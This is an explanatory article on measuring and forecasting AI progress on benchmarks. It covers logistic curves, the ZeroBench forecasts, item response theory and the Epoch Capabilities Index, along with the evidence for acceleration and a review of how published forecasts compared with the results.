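A line fitted only to record scores describes the best models, not the many cheaper ones that companies also release. DeepSeek-R1 was a strong model in January 2025, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, doesn't count it as a record in its trend data, because OpenAI's o1 had scored higher a month earlier.

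Fitting a line only to records also hides pauses. In the same data, Claude Fable 5 set the record in June 2026 and no model released up to mid-August beat it, but the line keeps rising through that period because it has no points there. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI therefore also tried other rules, such as fitting to the best score so far on each day or to every numbered release from three large developers. Its main conclusions held under all of them.

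### Why steady progress looks like an S

A straight line can't describe scores for long, because it eventually passes 100%. The usual alternative is the logistic curve,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

which climbs from near 0 to near 1 and is steepest at 50%. Suppose x stands for a model's ability relative to the test, and the best model's x rises by one unit every year:

| Year | x | Score | Gain on the year before |
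|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | – |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |

When most of the questions are of middling difficulty, scores rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even while ability rises at a constant pace. Weak models can't yet solve the middling questions, and strong models have only a few hard ones left to solve.

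The logit of a score p, ln(p / (1 − p)), inverts the curve to recover x. On this scale, going from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71, almost as large as going from 10% to 20% (0.81). Going from 10% to 12% is a gain of only 0.20.

### A forecast for ZeroBench

The best pass@5 on *ZeroBench* rose from 7% in February 2025 to 19% about a year later. A straight line through these two scores rises 12 percentage points a year and reaches 50% in September 2028, 3.6 years (43/12) after the first score. A logistic curve through them reaches 50% in May 2027. The scores have logits of −2.59 and −1.45, a gain of 1.14 a year, so the curve takes 2.3 years (2.59/1.14) to reach 50%, where the logit is zero.

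The two forecasts are 16 months apart, and the data can't show which is better. Both curves have two adjustable parameters and are fitted to two points, so both fit exactly and leave no error to compare.

The forecasts are also very sensitive to chance. On 100 questions, luck could easily have moved the first score by two points and the second by four:

| Scores a year apart | Straight line reaches 50% | Logistic curve reaches 50% |
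|---|---|---|
| 7% and 19% (measured) | September 2028 | May 2027 |
| 5% and 23% | August 2027 | October 2026 |
| 9% and 15% | December 2031 | February 2029 |

By comparison, the ceiling has little effect on the forecast date so far. If four of the 100 reference answers are wrong, so that the logistic curve levels off at 96%, the date moves by about a week. The pass@1 record can't be fitted because it starts at 0%, which has a logit of minus infinity.

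In October 2026, Meta's Muse Spark Open reportedly scored 50%, seven months earlier than the logistic curve forecast and almost two years earlier than the linear one. The second row of the table shows that chance alone could have produced the seven-month error, but the test set-up had probably changed too. If Meta again used Python and an LLM judge, as it almost certainly did in April, the 50% belongs to a different series from the scores used for the forecasts.

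| | Straight line | Logistic curve | Best score without tools | Best score with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 24% | 27% | 23% | 46% |
| October 2026 | 27% | 33% | – | 50% (reported) |

The July score without tools was close to both curves. Python raised the scores of the five models in Moonshot AI's July comparison by 0.84 to 1.05 logits, equal to nine to eleven months of progress at the rate of the logistic fit. Python could therefore account for the whole seven-month miss, without counting any points a lenient judge may have added.

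Some of the forecast's miss still reflects progress. Tools hardly helped the models in Moonshot's K2.5 report, so giving those models Python would barely have changed the curve. The mid-2026 models used Python much better, and a curve fitted to scores without tools can't include that improvement. Scores without tools show no acceleration up to July, so the evidence for faster progress on ZeroBench is about tool use.

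### Item response theory

To follow progress beyond the range of a single test, analysts join several tests together, usually with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It applies the logistic curve to each question, or item. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is

σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

where θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty and a_j is its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If the model is two units better than that, its chance is 88% with a slope of 1 and 73% with a slope of 0.5. A steep question therefore separates models sharply, but only if their abilities are close to its difficulty. A question with a wrong reference answer may have a slope near zero or even below it, because better models are no more likely to match the wrong answer.

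A program estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, adjusting them until the predicted chances match the recorded answers as closely as possible.

The same method can compare models that took different tests. In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 1:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 50% |

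Model B's ability is two units above the difficulty of the easy test and one unit below that of the hard test, so the hard test is three units harder. A's ability equals the difficulty of the easy test, and C's equals that of the hard one. C is therefore three units better than A, although no test included both. The method also predicts the missing scores, 95% for C on the easy test and 5% for A on the hard one.

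This comparison depends entirely on B. If leaked answers had raised B's score on the easy test from 73% to 88%, the real distance between A and C would be two units instead of three. If the slopes are also unknown, the comparison requires several models that took both tests.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treated each whole benchmark as if it were one question, because many evaluators publish only average scores. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

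σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

with C for capability, D for difficulty and α for slope. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairs. Adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The fit uses no release dates, but when Ho and colleagues plotted the results against time, the best models had improved along a roughly straight line. The rate was 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 0.55 units is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

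Epoch AI regularly updates its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks according to its *Overview*. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that takes about two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI. A benchmark can therefore saturate quickly just because its questions are similar in difficulty.

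#### Signs of acceleration

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the rate of progress. The best fit had a break in April 2024, with progress of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after it, a ratio of 1.95. On its own, this is weak evidence of acceleration, because the same procedure detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average when they ran it on simulated data that had none.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Epoch AI reports that growth in this measure also sped up, by 40% in October 2024.

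In a more careful test in April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, used them to predict the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On three of four measures, including the ECI and the time horizon, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

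With data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. If the trend continues, a record-setting model at the end of 2026 should have an ECI of about 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June.

The latest evidence suggests that progress has accelerated again, at least at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR investigated the company and estimated that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence comes from models Anthropic hasn't released, and Mowshowitz says the public models alone could also fit a single sudden jump, with the rate otherwise unchanged.

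#### How much of the index is about images

Only about six of the 38 benchmarks in the Rosetta Stone data use images or video. In GeoBench, models identify where a photograph was taken. VideoMME has questions about videos, and the Visual Physics Comprehension Test shows simple physical scenes. In OSWorld and OSUniverse, models operate a computer from screenshots, and some ScienceQA questions include a picture. Neither ZeroBench nor MMMU-Pro is among the 38.

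The evidence of acceleration comes from an even narrower range of subjects. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers automatically and developers can use the results to train models. A program can also check a total of menu prices or a count of dumbbells, so the same kind of training may work for images, but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can't show whether it has.

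### Objections to a single scale

The formula gives each model a single ability score, but models have different strengths. Several Claude models did worse on GeoBench than their overall capability predicted, while Gemini models did better. On SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. Someone who relied on the index but cared mainly about vision would therefore underrate Gemini and overrate Claude.

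Ho and colleagues accept this but argue that one number still predicts most of the scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variation on average. Capability also explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which were not used in the fit. These results are good support for using the index to measure large differences over several years, but much weaker support for using it to compare two current models on one visual test. GPT-5.6 Sol has an ECI of 161 and Kimi K3 has 157, but on ZeroBench without tools Sol scored 17% and K3 scored 23%. Chance could explain that gap, but the index gives no reason to expect K3 to do as well as Sol.

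A high ECI doesn't guarantee useful work either. When Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee, according to *Our latest work*. The six included the index's top two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

#### Scores from mixed set-ups

Many of the scores come from outside sources, which may use different prompts and tools for different models. When a model had scores from several settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest, which favors models that evaluators have tested more often. Developers may also publish only their better results.

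Epoch AI responds that it runs some benchmarks itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad scores. Since November 2026, it has also used a Bayesian version of the formula, which estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark. If scores on one benchmark fit badly because evaluators tested each model differently, that benchmark should have less influence.

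Both measures help with errors that differ from model to model, but they don't help much when the set-up changes for nearly all models at once. If evaluators tested most 2025 models without Python and most 2026 models with it, the gain from Python would appear in the fitted curve as a gain in ability.

#### Questions at the floor

Scores near zero are a poor measure of ability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 180 and a slope of 0.2 on the ECI scale, a model at 130 would score 0.005% and a model at 145 would score 0.09%. With 100 questions, both would nearly always get zero, although they are about a year of progress apart. Zero scores also don't determine the benchmark's difficulty, since a difficulty of 200 would produce the same result.

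Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason. The current ECI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for each benchmark's guessing rate and ceiling. This excludes models tested only on benchmarks that were much too hard or too easy for them. But it doesn't determine the difficulty of a new benchmark that every model fails. The 20 zeros on ZeroBench at release would have placed its difficulty far above every model's ability, without indicating how far.

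### How benchmark forecasts have fared

Most published forecasts since early 2025 have been too low. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of them with the results. Todd had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025, and was more optimistic than most of its members:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
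|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public made the least accurate forecasts. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The largest error came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

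Todd gives two reasons for the low numbers. In early 2025, it wasn't clear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the old rate and the new one. On the ECI, the old rate was 6 points a year and the new one is 14, so a halfway forecast would be 10. After 18 months, such a forecast is six points too low, or about five months behind.

The other reason is that scores follow an S-curve. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is a sign of a coming rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Forecasters who add the same number of points every year will predict scores that are too low whenever a benchmark is in the lower half of its curve, even if ability rises steadily.

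Fitting a line to an index avoids the second mistake but not the first. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to their capability estimates up to September 2024, a cutoff they chose as the hardest case, and checked its forecast for the following year. The forecast was slightly too low because reasoning models arrived just after the cutoff.

All these forecasts cover the same period, so their errors aren't independent. An unexpected acceleration or slowdown could make nearly all of them wrong in the same direction. The size of the error also depends on the subject. FrontierMath scores rose by about 3.2 logits in the first nine months of 2026, while ZeroBench's best pass@5 without tools rose by 1.4 logits in the 17 months to July. A forecaster who raised every estimate to match the surprise in mathematics would have been much too high on ZeroBench without tools, where both simple curves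 were already slightly above the July score.
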